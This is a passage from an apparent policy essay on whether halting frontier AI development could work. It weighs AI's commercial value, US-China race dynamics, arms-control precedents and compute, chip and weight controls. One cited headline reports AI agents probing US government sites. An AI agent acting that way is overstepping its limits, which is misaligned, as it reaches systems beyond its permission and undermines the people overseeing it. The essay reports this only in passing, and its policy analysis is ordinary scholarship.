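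It is unclear whether AI could be held back that long. Barnett and colleagues give examples of restrictions that failed much faster. American controls on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s as the software spread over the internet. In the early 19th century Britain banned exports of industrial machinery, but smugglers carried the designs abroad. The practical disagreement is over whether a pause could last five years or thirty, and their essay gives no estimate. They would oppose even a short delay, because they expect automation to bring medical cures and great wealth. That argument concerns whether restraint is wise, and it would matter less if restraint were impossible.

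### What AI earns in late 2026

When AI Impacts wrote up its cases in 2023, annual funding for AI was around $100 billion, which was small compared with the trillions at stake in geoengineering. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That is more than twice the 2023 figure for annual AI funding and 84% more than the four companies spent in the same quarter a year earlier. They expect to spend $720–740 billion over the full year. Some of this pays for warehouses and ordinary computing, but AI accounts for much of the growth.

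Sales have grown even faster. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the three months to September, against $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Sacra's *Anthropic* estimates that its annualised revenue reached $80 billion by the end of October, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. Companies usually calculate such figures by multiplying the latest month's revenue by 12, so they are accurate for a full year only if customers keep buying at the same rate (Willison 2026). OpenAI was earning about $2 billion a month in the spring, according to Neowin's *Anthropic's revenue run-rate surges to $30B, surpassing OpenAI*. By then more than 1,000 businesses were each spending over $1 million a year with Anthropic, so adoption had spread well beyond curious individuals trying the technology.

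AI companies can have revenue without making a profit. Nolan reports that Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, mainly because it had to buy expensive computing power at short notice. It would have made a profit without stock-based pay and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations. Price cuts and discounts also reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. If competition keeps pushing prices down, customers may get much of AI's value.

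Investors have become less confident, but they are still paying a great deal for AI shares. Those shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026) describes growing nervousness about the sums going into the industry. Anthropic still raised a record $81.3 billion when it went public in November (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The offer price valued it at about $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in May (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range*, 2026). The shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day, while American share indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

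On these figures, AI is already worth more to a single company than any technology in AI Impacts' cases appears to have been to a single actor. Companies also earn this money within months of releasing a new model, whereas nuclear plants take years to earn anything. If the tendency that the earlier cases suggest holds, persuading companies to give up AI altogether would be harder than any of the refusals AI Impacts studied.

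### What a halt would take away

A halt on training new models wouldn't necessarily eliminate all of this value. Under the narrower halt that MIRI's Barnett describes, companies would keep selling existing models. The loss would be the extra value that further progress would have added.

Anthropic's recent growth gives a rough idea of the size of that difference. If every developer had stopped training new models in September 2025, Anthropic's quarterly revenue a year later would have been at most $15.6 billion lower, which is all of its growth over that year. The loss would probably have been smaller, by an unknown amount, because some customers who bought newer models would have bought older ones if nothing better had existed.

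Share prices are even harder to interpret. A value of $1.5 trillion is about 22 times Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate, so investors are paying for growth. Some of that growth could come from new customers for existing models and some from models that don't exist yet. Anthropic has also committed to spending $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. It needs sales to keep rising to meet those commitments, so its managers and shareholders would have good reason to oppose a halt even if it left current sales untouched.

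The loss would also grow with time. If existing models were worth 100 units a year, and wider use raised this by 10% annually while continued development raised it by 50%, a halt would give up 40 units in the first year and almost 600 in the fifth. These growth rates are invented, but any steady gap between them has the same effect. A country that declines to build a set number of reactors gives up roughly the same amount of electricity each year, whereas a halt on AI might give up fairly little at first and much more later.

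Current models are good substitutes for better ones in much everyday work, so by Mechanize's reasoning, halting development should be easier than giving up AI altogether. They are less adequate for someone who wants a cure that no existing model can find, or for a government that fears a rival will build something stronger. Superintelligence could be worth more than everything else considered here if it worked as its developers hope, but a leader who expected to lose control of it wouldn't count those benefits as something given up. The size of the sacrifice therefore depends partly on how dangerous the decision-maker thinks the technology is, and people disagree far more about the danger of AI than about the price of electricity.

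The comparison below uses AI Impacts' estimates of total value for the first three technologies.

| Technology | Total value | Value one decision-maker could capture | Substitutes | Speed of payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | About $10 billion a year for a large country | Emissions cuts, at much higher cost; levees for coastal cities | Cooling within months or years; largest benefits decades away |
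| Nuclear power | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Up to $16 billion a year in lower American electricity costs | Gas, coal and renewables | Often 10–20 years |
| Covid challenge trials | $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives, once | Little for vaccine makers; almost nothing for ethics boards | Conventional trials, which take longer | Months |
| Human cloning | No estimate; probably small | Mostly personal value to a few wealthy buyers | None for an exact genetic copy | About a year for a parent; decades or more for a country |
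| Nuclear weapons | No estimate | Very large for some states, small for others | Conventional weapons, which are far weaker; a powerful ally | Immediate once a state has a working arsenal |
| Existing AI models | At least $100 billion a year in sales by two companies | About $80 billion a year in revenue for Anthropic, before costs | Human workers and older software | Months |
| More capable AI | Unknown, possibly larger than all the others | Unknown; part of Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation | Existing models, for many tasks | Probably months after release |

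## Rivals who might not stop

A government might be willing to give up the benefits of advanced AI and still refuse to stop alone. If a rival carried on, the country that stopped would still be exposed to the danger and would have less say over what happened afterwards. How much each government expects to lose by stopping therefore depends partly on what it expects its rivals to do.

### Two models of the race

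People often compare the race to build superintelligence to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by pressing ahead, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both held back. If AI development works this way, neither side can put much trust in the other's promise to hold back unless someone can enforce it.

Carlsmith argues that the situation between rivals may be closer to a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, while either can catch a hare alone. Each wants to go after the stag if the other will, and the hare if not.

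Carlsmith illustrates this with invented numbers. The chance of human extinction is 50% if your country rushes and builds superintelligence first, and 60% if your rival builds it first. If neither rushes, the chance falls to 10% because researchers have more time to make it safe. Survivors live in a world led by your country, led by the rival, or shared between them.

To compare the choices, we also need to know how much you value each of these worlds. Set extinction at 0 and a world led by your country at 1. Call the value of a world led by the rival *v*, which is less than 1, and the value of a shared one *s*. Assume too that if both countries rush, each is equally likely to finish first. Your expected value is then:

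| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0.9*s* | 0.4*v* |
| You rush | 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.2*v* |

If the rival rushes, you do better by rushing too whenever 0.25 + 0.2*v* is greater than 0.4*v*. That is true for any *v* below 1.25, and so for every country that prefers its own leadership. If the rival holds back, you do better by holding back too as long as 0.9*s* is greater than 0.5, or *s* is above about 0.56. When the rival's preferences mirror yours, the game has two stable outcomes: both countries hold back or both rush. In either case, neither gains by changing course alone.

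Whether *s* is above 0.56 depends largely on how people see the rival. If the value of a shared world is exactly halfway between the other two, *s* is above 0.56 only if *v* is above about 0.11. A leader who thinks living under the rival would be barely better than extinction is therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, even if the leader accepts all of Carlsmith's risk figures.

A stag hunt still requires trust. If *v* is 0.4 and *s* is 0.7, you should hold back only if you think the rival is at least 57% likely to do the same. If *v* is 0.2 and *s* is 0.6, that threshold rises to 84%. Carlsmith warns that pessimism can be self-fulfilling, because a country that assumes its rival will rush has reason to rush first.

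Good information can replace much of this trust. Suppose each country could see the other start to rush and could catch up at once. Holding back would then be the better choice even if the rival seemed likely to cheat, because the worst outcome would be the race that would have happened anyway.

The case for restraint could also be stronger than this. Two rushed projects may be more dangerous than one, because either could go wrong. If *v* is 0.4 and the chance of extinction when both countries rush is nearly 80%, instead of the 55% assumed in the table, a country does better to hold back whatever its rival does.

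### When one side doubts the danger

Now suppose the rival's leader thinks superintelligence carries no risk of extinction. To that leader, rushing alone is worth 1 and mutual restraint is worth only *s*, so the rival rushes even if you hold back. You then do better by rushing too. A single sceptic therefore rules out the cautious outcome, however worried the other side is.

A treaty that both sides could enforce might not help if one side is a sceptic, who may prefer a race to mutual restraint, especially if they expect to win. With an 80% chance of winning and *v* at 0.4, the sceptic values the race at 0.88 and a shared world at 0.7. Players in a prisoner's dilemma would sign the treaty because both prefer mutual restraint to a race. Carlsmith accepts that a leader who prefers the race makes the situation worse than a prisoner's dilemma.

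But a sceptic can have reason to match a rival's restraint without being certain of the danger. Suppose a leader thinks that either Carlsmith's figures are right or AI poses no risk. If *s* is 0.7, this leader should match the rival's restraint once the figures seem more than 70% likely to be right. If *s* is 0.9, the threshold falls to 24%. Better terms can therefore make up for some doubt about the danger, which matters because diplomats can change terms more easily than they can settle a scientific dispute.

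### The Baruch Plan

The Baruch Plan was the first attempt at nuclear arms control, and it failed within a year. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented it to the United Nations in 1946. The plan would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. Any country that broke the rules would have faced punishment, and no great power could have used its veto to escape that punishment. The United States, then the only country with the bomb, would have given up its weapons once the controls were working.

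The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first and controls later. Under Baruch's plan, it would have had to open its territory to inspectors and abandon its own bomb project while the Americans still had their bombs. Even after destroying them, the Americans would have known how to make more. The authority would also have answered to a United Nations in which most members sided with Washington. American leaders feared that if they disarmed first, the Soviet Union would build a bomb in secret and veto any punishment. Less than three weeks after Baruch's speech, the United States tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll.

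Neither side could reassure the other, partly because one could see much more than the other. Soviet spies had supplied detailed information from inside the American bomb project, while the Americans had no satellites and knew little about Soviet laboratories. In July 1949 American intelligence analysts thought the Soviet Union would most probably have its first bomb in 1953, but it tested one that August. Only intrusive inspections could have given the Americans the information they needed, and Soviet leaders saw such inspections as spying.

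In Carlsmith's example neither country has built superintelligence yet, whereas in 1946 the United States already had the bomb. A shared order on American terms was probably worth little to Stalin, who in August 1945 had ordered an all-out effort to build one. Better terms might not have changed that. Zaidi and Dafoe, whose history of the plan Hatz reviews, attribute the plan's failure to a combination of early Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. Because these causes were all present at once, we can't tell from this case which of them an AI agreement would most need to avoid.

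Zaidi and Dafoe also draw the more hopeful lesson that a frightening new technology can briefly widen what governments are willing to discuss. Between 1944 and 1951, proposals that would normally have seemed naive received serious attention, and influential people considered giving up the American nuclear monopoly, although the discussions produced no agreement.

### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

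The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 lasted for 30 years. It limited the systems that the United States and the Soviet Union could build to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. They limited defences because each side feared that the other might strike first if it had good ones. A country could destroy most of its enemy's missiles on the ground and rely on its interceptors to stop the few fired in retaliation. The enemy would expect this and build more missiles in advance.

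The Soviet government did not accept this reasoning at first. When American officials put it to Premier Alexei Kosygin in 1967, he replied that defence was moral and that the problem was offensive weapons. Five years later his government signed the treaty. A side that at first rejects the other's account of the danger can therefore change its mind, though here both sides already accepted that nuclear weapons could destroy them.

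The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to defend two sites each, with up to 100 interceptors per site. They later reduced the limit to one site each. Neither country was giving up much that worked, because interceptors were expensive and an attacker could overwhelm them by adding warheads. The United States closed its only site in 1976, after a few months of operation.

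The two governments could also check on each other without inspectors. Missile defence needed enormous radars that took years to build and that satellites could photograph, and both countries promised not to interfere with those satellites. In 1983 the Americans spotted a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. The two sides could take such complaints to a joint commission. The secret Soviet biological weapons programme was harder to spot, because its laboratories looked much like ordinary ones.

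The treaty came close to the stag hunt in which each side can watch the other. A country that kept to the limits risked little, because it would see a violation long before the new defences could protect anyone. But this stability extended only to defences, and both sides added thousands of nuclear warheads over the following decade.

The treaty ended when one side's interests changed. It allowed either party to leave with six months' notice, and President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001. His administration wanted defences against small attacks by countries such as North Korea, which had never joined the treaty. The Soviet Union no longer existed, and US officials worried much less about how Russia would respond. Vladimir Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. But in 2018 he presented several new nuclear weapons as a response to it.

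### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

The United States and China have begun to talk about the dangers of AI, but they have not agreed to limit its development. In June 2026 the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said his country's "biggest risk" on AI was that China would get ahead, as Seth (2026) reports in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. In September he proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents, and he kept American limits on chip exports out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

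Donald Trump and Xi Jinping accepted the idea at a summit in Washington later that month. They agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, though Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs. Trump then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He said the country was leading China "by a lot" and would keep its lead (Condon 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

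Trump thinks fears about AI are overblown and also expects to win, the combination that makes a race most attractive in the model. Xi has spoken more cautiously. At their next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, he urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI at the same gathering, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi's caution may be sincere, but a country that is behind also has an interest in slowing its rival, so his words alone are weak evidence that China would hold back.

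A large American lead would weaken the case for refusing to slow down. Carlsmith points out that a leader can use part of its lead for safety work without being overtaken, which he calls "burning a lead". A country a year ahead could delay by several months and still finish first. Bessent has said that China is probably many years behind in making chips. That should give the United States more room for caution, provided its lead in chips also gives it a long lead in AI.

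The talks have produced some further cooperation. Bessent said after Shenzhen that both leaders wanted humans involved in any decision to launch a major military operation (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The governments also plan to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026)). The United States tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting.

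### What the AI talks lack

The incident channel is the clearest parallel to the ABM Treaty, which also gave two dominant powers a regular way to raise concerns. However, the treaty's joint commission in the 1970s dealt with limits that both sides had already accepted, and Washington and Beijing have no such limits to discuss. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), they had not announced who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

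They also lack an agreed way to check each other's work. Barnett and Scher think that countries can probably see much of each other's frontier AI development now, because it takes many thousands of advanced chips, but that this could change. Satellite photographs can show a data centre, but not whether the chips inside are training a forbidden model or serving customers. Some researchers propose tracking the chips. Even a reliable warning might come late, since a training run can take weeks or months, while a missile-defence radar took years to build.

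Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, think a broad AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers agree on what would make AI competition stable and see a benefit in mutual restraint. Rough equality between the powers might help, because neither side would be asking the other to stay behind permanently. But it could also make a race more dangerous, since Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors pose a particular risk.

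Sharing safety methods may build trust, but it also requires some trust to begin with. Jeffrey Ding studied American efforts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Hatz reports that he found that the more complex the technology, the more closely the countries had to work together, and the more each risked revealing secrets. Similarly, a government that explains how it tests a powerful model may reveal what the model can do.

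In November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a Manchester Compact, which he wants the G20 group of large economies to adopt during Britain's presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims: humans can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and incidents, independent experts check their work, and AI serves the public good. None of these would require anyone to stop building more capable models, so countries would give up much less under the compact than under a halt.

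If countries let outside experts examine their leading models, the compact could give rivals some of the information they now lack. But Britain's AI Security Institute warns that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and may not work on more powerful systems, as The Straits Times reports in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). So the experts might be unable to tell whether a model is safe, even with full access to it. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs both the United States and China, but Trump had rejected global rules less than two weeks before Burnham announced the plan.

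### Rival companies and antitrust law

Companies within a single country face a similar problem. Even if American developers as a group are well ahead of China, none of them can use that lead to slow down if its American competitors are close behind. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement describing intense pressure not to slow down alone and asking the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

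On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging companies to cooperate on slowing down. The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for these companies' chatbots sued on behalf of subscribers across the country. They argued that the companies had illegally agreed to slow progress, which would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

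American antitrust law allows a company to slow down on its own but generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce. The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement, and similar public statements may not be enough. Even if they prove one, the companies may not be able to defend it on safety grounds. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a professional society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding and argued that price competition would lead to unsafe work. The Court held that competitors can't defend such a ban by claiming that competition itself is harmful.

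The suit leaves room for government action. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down alone, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also accept that companies may ask for regulation. Amodei had already anticipated the legal problem in his essay and asked the government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least enable them.

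If a law applied to every American developer, companies would not need a private agreement or have to trust their competitors to hold back too. Carlsmith is more hopeful about this kind of restraint than about international agreements, because a national government can already make and enforce rules for everyone in its territory. But the law would not bind Chinese developers, so American politicians who fear losing to China would have a reason to oppose it.

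## Inputs that can be controlled and inputs that spread

Officials enforcing a law or treaty that limits AI can't watch every programmer. For some other technologies, governments have made enforcement manageable by controlling an essential physical input. They restricted nuclear weapons by controlling uranium and plutonium, and they protected the ozone layer by limiting production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Both regimes have lasted for decades, though neither has controlled its materials completely. Advanced chips could play a similar part for AI, but AI also depends on methods, skilled people and computer files, and inspectors can't track files by weight as they can uranium or CFCs.

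### Counting plutonium

The principles of a fission bomb have been public for decades, but anyone who wants to build one still needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are both hard to make. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and enrichment plants raise that share by spinning uranium gas through thousands of centrifuges. Plutonium forms inside nuclear reactors. To extract it, a reprocessing plant has to dissolve intensely radioactive used fuel and separate the plutonium chemically. An agency that can follow the material through these plants has a good chance of noticing a bomb programme, even if the country's physicists already know how to design a bomb.

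The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) audits nuclear material. As Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, governments must declare what they have and where, and inspectors check the declarations. They count containers, tip them to judge their weight, measure radiation and send samples to laboratories. Seals and cameras monitor the material between visits. A cheat could take a lot from a few containers or a little from many, so inspectors check many containers roughly and a random sample precisely. Even a false declaration can help inspectors. Syria said it had bought large amounts of the mineral barite for hospital radiation rooms, but the shipping papers gave a different purpose, and the IAEA concluded that Syria had very likely tried to build a secret reactor.

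Inspectors also need to know how much missing material matters. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material at which it can't rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Inspectors try to visit often enough to detect a loss that large before anyone could turn the material into a weapon. According to Baker, this usually means every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material.

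These figures leave room for error. Moore (2025) notes in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and it is already short of money. Plants that process material in bulk are especially hard to audit. A plant that separated 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1% would have an uncertainty of 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

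The worst leaks came from sites that governments never declared. Inspectors originally concentrated on known facilities, and in the early 1990s Iraq came close to making nuclear weapons in secret ones. In response, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more information and sites. By 2024, 137 of the 182 states with comprehensive inspection agreements had also brought an Additional Protocol into force, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The IAEA was confident that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in only 75 of those 137. For 61 others, it could confirm only that the declared material remained in peaceful use.

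Baker found no known major failure of the inspection system where the Additional Protocol applies. That record is encouraging, but it can't include undiscovered programmes.

Knowledge and equipment also spread. In the 1970s the engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. But designs alone weren't enough to build a bomb. Libya bought parts as well, and was still far from a bomb when it gave up its programme in 2003.

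### Capping CFC production

CFCs were common in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 defined a country's consumption of CFCs as production plus imports minus exports, so governments could calculate it from the records of chemical companies and customs offices without inspecting refrigerators. There were few producers, and the American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's supply. DuPont and its competitors were also developing substitutes, which they could expect to sell once CFCs were gone. The treaty banned trade in CFCs with countries that didn't join, so no country could stay out and supply the members. Rich countries ended almost all production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010.

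The gap between those dates created a black market. Some factories abroad could still make CFCs, and American drivers still wanted them for their cars' air conditioning. Trade in recycled CFCs remained legal, so smugglers labelled new ones as recycled. In the mid-1990s, CFCs were reportedly second only to cocaine in value among contraband entering Miami.

Atmospheric scientists discovered a later violation by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one of these chemicals, CFC-11, had been rising since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan then helped researchers trace much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions soon fell. Training an AI model leaves no chemical trace, so inspectors could not detect it this way.

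### How an AI chip reaches a data centre

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium, because compute largely determines how capable a model is. That would mean controlling both the chips and the components used to make them.

The supply chain begins with lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon with light. The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. ASML has never sold one to China because the Dutch government, under American pressure, has not allowed it. Epoch AI expects Chinese companies won't have equivalent machines of their own until after 2030. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, therefore has to expose some layers of a chip several times with older machines, which is slower and more expensive. Its best process in mass production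 fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the process Nvidia uses for its newest chips fits 224 million.

In the next step, fabrication, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the leading AI chips in a small number of plants. High-bandwidth memory then goes into the same package as the processor and supplies it with data. Three companies, two South Korean and one American, make most of this memory.

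This memory is the main limit on Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, and that half of them will use a slower kind of memory. About two-thirds of the rest depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch AI assumes that the stockpile will run out this year. Huawei's 2026 output will have the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, while Nvidia's will have that of 23 million, so Huawei's total will be less than 4% of Nvidia's. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much memory in 2028 as it could get from Chinese suppliers, its output would still be about 11% of Nvidia's.

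The finished chips go into data centres, which are hard to hide when they are large. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI used commercial satellite images to study a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. The buildings look almost identical, but those in one zone have too few cooling towers for AI chips. In the other two zones, Epoch AI used the size and number of cooling units to estimate how much power the computers could draw. Water vapour above a tower and the blur of turning fans suggested that the buildings were in use. Combining this evidence with Huawei's chip sales, Epoch AI estimated that the site had the computing power of 81,000 H100s, about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee.

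Photographs provide a lot of information, but the estimate could be as low as 36,000 or as high as 141,000. A treaty inspector would need more precision, and a violator could avoid large sites altogether. A thousand H100s and their cooling draw roughly 1.5 megawatts, no more than many ordinary factories. Inspectors would therefore need to enter buildings and check chips against records, as they do with nuclear material. Baker thinks this is feasible and would cost no more than nuclear inspections, if engineers first develop secure ways to check what a chip has done without exposing its owner's secrets. The IAEA spent about $150 million on verification in 2022.

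### Smuggled, rented and licensed chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had nonetheless brought chips with the computing power of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This was roughly a third of China's AI compute. At peak speed, 660,000 H100s could repeat the largest known training run in about nine days, if someone could connect them all.

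Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. It added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing, then allowed for cases nobody had caught. It also estimated how many dealers were selling banned chips in China and how many each sold. The two methods gave 530,000 and 700,000, but both rely on guesses about hidden activity. Epoch AI's central assumption is that investigators detect only a quarter of what smugglers divert.

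Records from 2026 are evidence that the leak is large. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. In August, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people, including a senior manager at Nvidia, over a scheme involving 130 of the company's most advanced servers (China Economic Review, *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China*, 2026). In several cases, American prosecutors have described falsely labeled goods and companies that appeared legitimate (EconoTimes, *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*).

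These controls face a difficulty that a joint halt might avoid. The United States is trying to deny chips to China, whose government wants them and where dealers can legally sell banned chips once they arrive. If Beijing had agreed to a halt, it would have its own reasons to look for smugglers. But it would also have to account for several hundred thousand chips without proper paperwork, and other countries would have to believe its count.

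Much of the leakage has been legal. Until recently, Chinese developers could rent Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an American effort to map these arrangements after the release of Kimi K3, a powerful Chinese model. The people who control a chokepoint can also open it whenever they prefer the revenue or the diplomatic benefit, and Washington has relaxed its rules. In January 2026 it began to consider licences for sales to China of the H200, which is about as fast as the H100. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could permit exports of up to a million chips, more than Epoch AI's central estimate for the total smuggled by the end of 2025.

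A November 2026 rule tightened American controls by restricting overseas rental and requiring licences for five countries where the risk of smuggling was high. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates that strict enforcement, together with an end to H200 licences, would give the United States 12 times as much AI compute as China in 2027, instead of six times. By 2030 the ratio could be from 5 to 17, depending mostly on how many chips China learns to make. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November, argues that tighter controls speed up that learning. If he is right, controls meant to preserve the American lead could create a second supply chain, and anyone enforcing a later halt would then have more factories to monitor.

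Chips also lose value in a race much faster than plutonium does. New AI computing capacity doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI. If the world's total stock grows at the same pace, chips that made up 3% of it at the end of 2025 will make up about 0.5% two years later. This decline helps a country that only wants to stay ahead of smugglers, but it helps much less with a halt, because old chips can still do as many calculations and better methods get more out of each calculation.

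| | Nuclear material | CFCs | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration | Few enrichment and reprocessing plants | Few large chemical companies | One maker of the most advanced lithography machines; one dominant manufacturer |
| Detectability | Radiation, and traces on surfaces | Emissions measurable in the air | Large data centres visible from space; small clusters easy to hide |
| Main leaks | Undeclared plants and equipment sales | False labels and illegal factories | Smuggling, overseas rental and relaxed export rules |
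| Shelf life | Thousands of years or more | Years in storage | Years in use, though newer chips soon outclass them |
| Amount needed | Almost constant | Less as substitutes improved | Much less each year for the same capability |

### Better methods reduce the chips needed

A bomb needs about as much plutonium today as it did in 1945. If that amount had fallen threefold a year, IAEA inspectors would have had to lower their 8-kilogram threshold to 33 grams within five years. Controls on compute face this problem because algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability. MIRI's Barnett cites estimates that this requirement falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

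If training a model takes an amount of compute *C* today and the amount needed falls by a factor of *g* each year, training an equally capable model will take *C*/*g*ᵗ after *t* years. The compute needed will have fallen a hundredfold when *g*ᵗ = 100, or *t* = log(100)/log(*g*). That takes about 4.2 years if *g* is 3, 2 years if *g* is 10 and 1.1 years if *g* is 60. A training run that requires 100,000 chips today would then require 1,000.

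Officials can respond by tightening the rules as methods improve. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests that experts regularly test models and lower the permitted amount of training compute when developers reach the same performance with less. This works for a while, but each reduction brings more universities and small companies under inspection. Eventually the limit would be low enough to cover hardware that ordinary people own.

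Nobody knows whether methods would keep improving at the same rate during a halt. Researchers would lose the large experiments they use to test new ideas. Small models have also improved partly by learning from the output of larger ones, and that source of improvement would run out if nobody trained larger ones. But existing models already help with AI research and would still be available.

Developers may also learn to spread training over many small sites. In ordinary training, chips exchange results after every step, so they need very fast connections and usually sit close together. In distributed training, each site can work on its own copy of the model for many steps before sharing its changes over the internet. Barnett notes that leading companies still publish research on these methods. Governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, ask internet providers to look for suspicious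 traffic, or monitor smaller clusters. However, skilled cheats might disguise the traffic, and monitoring more clusters is more intrusive.

### Skilled people and model weights

Few researchers can advance the most capable models, so governments could in principle keep track of those who can. Barnett suggests interviewing them regularly about their work, and thinks other countries would probably notice if many leading researchers disappeared into a secret programme. A partial precedent is the centre that the United States, Japan, Russia and the European Community set up in Moscow after the Soviet collapse. It paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research, so that they had less reason to sell their skills abroad. Tracking people would be much less useful once AI systems could do the research themselves.

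Model weights are harder to control than people. Developers normally keep many copies during training, on different chips and from different stages, so deleting the final version doesn't remove the model. A developer could hide a copy more easily than an outsider could steal one. Running that copy would take little hardware. If a model needs 100,000 chips to train and eight to run, someone with eight chips could run one copy, and the chips that trained it could run 12,500 at once. If the model could do AI research, its users might also use it to improve AI methods without a large training run.

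Some developers publish their models' weights, which makes control harder still. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best of these open-weight models were on average about three months behind the most capable models. At the end of 2026 the best ones are Chinese and are still only some months behind. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, writes that the release of Kimi K3 squeezed a year of unresolved policy debate into one news cycle. If this pattern holds, when one company trains a dangerous model and keeps it private, another may publish the weights of a similar one within a year. A halt would have to begin before any company trained such a model, or at least before the others caught up.

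### When the United States tried to contain encryption

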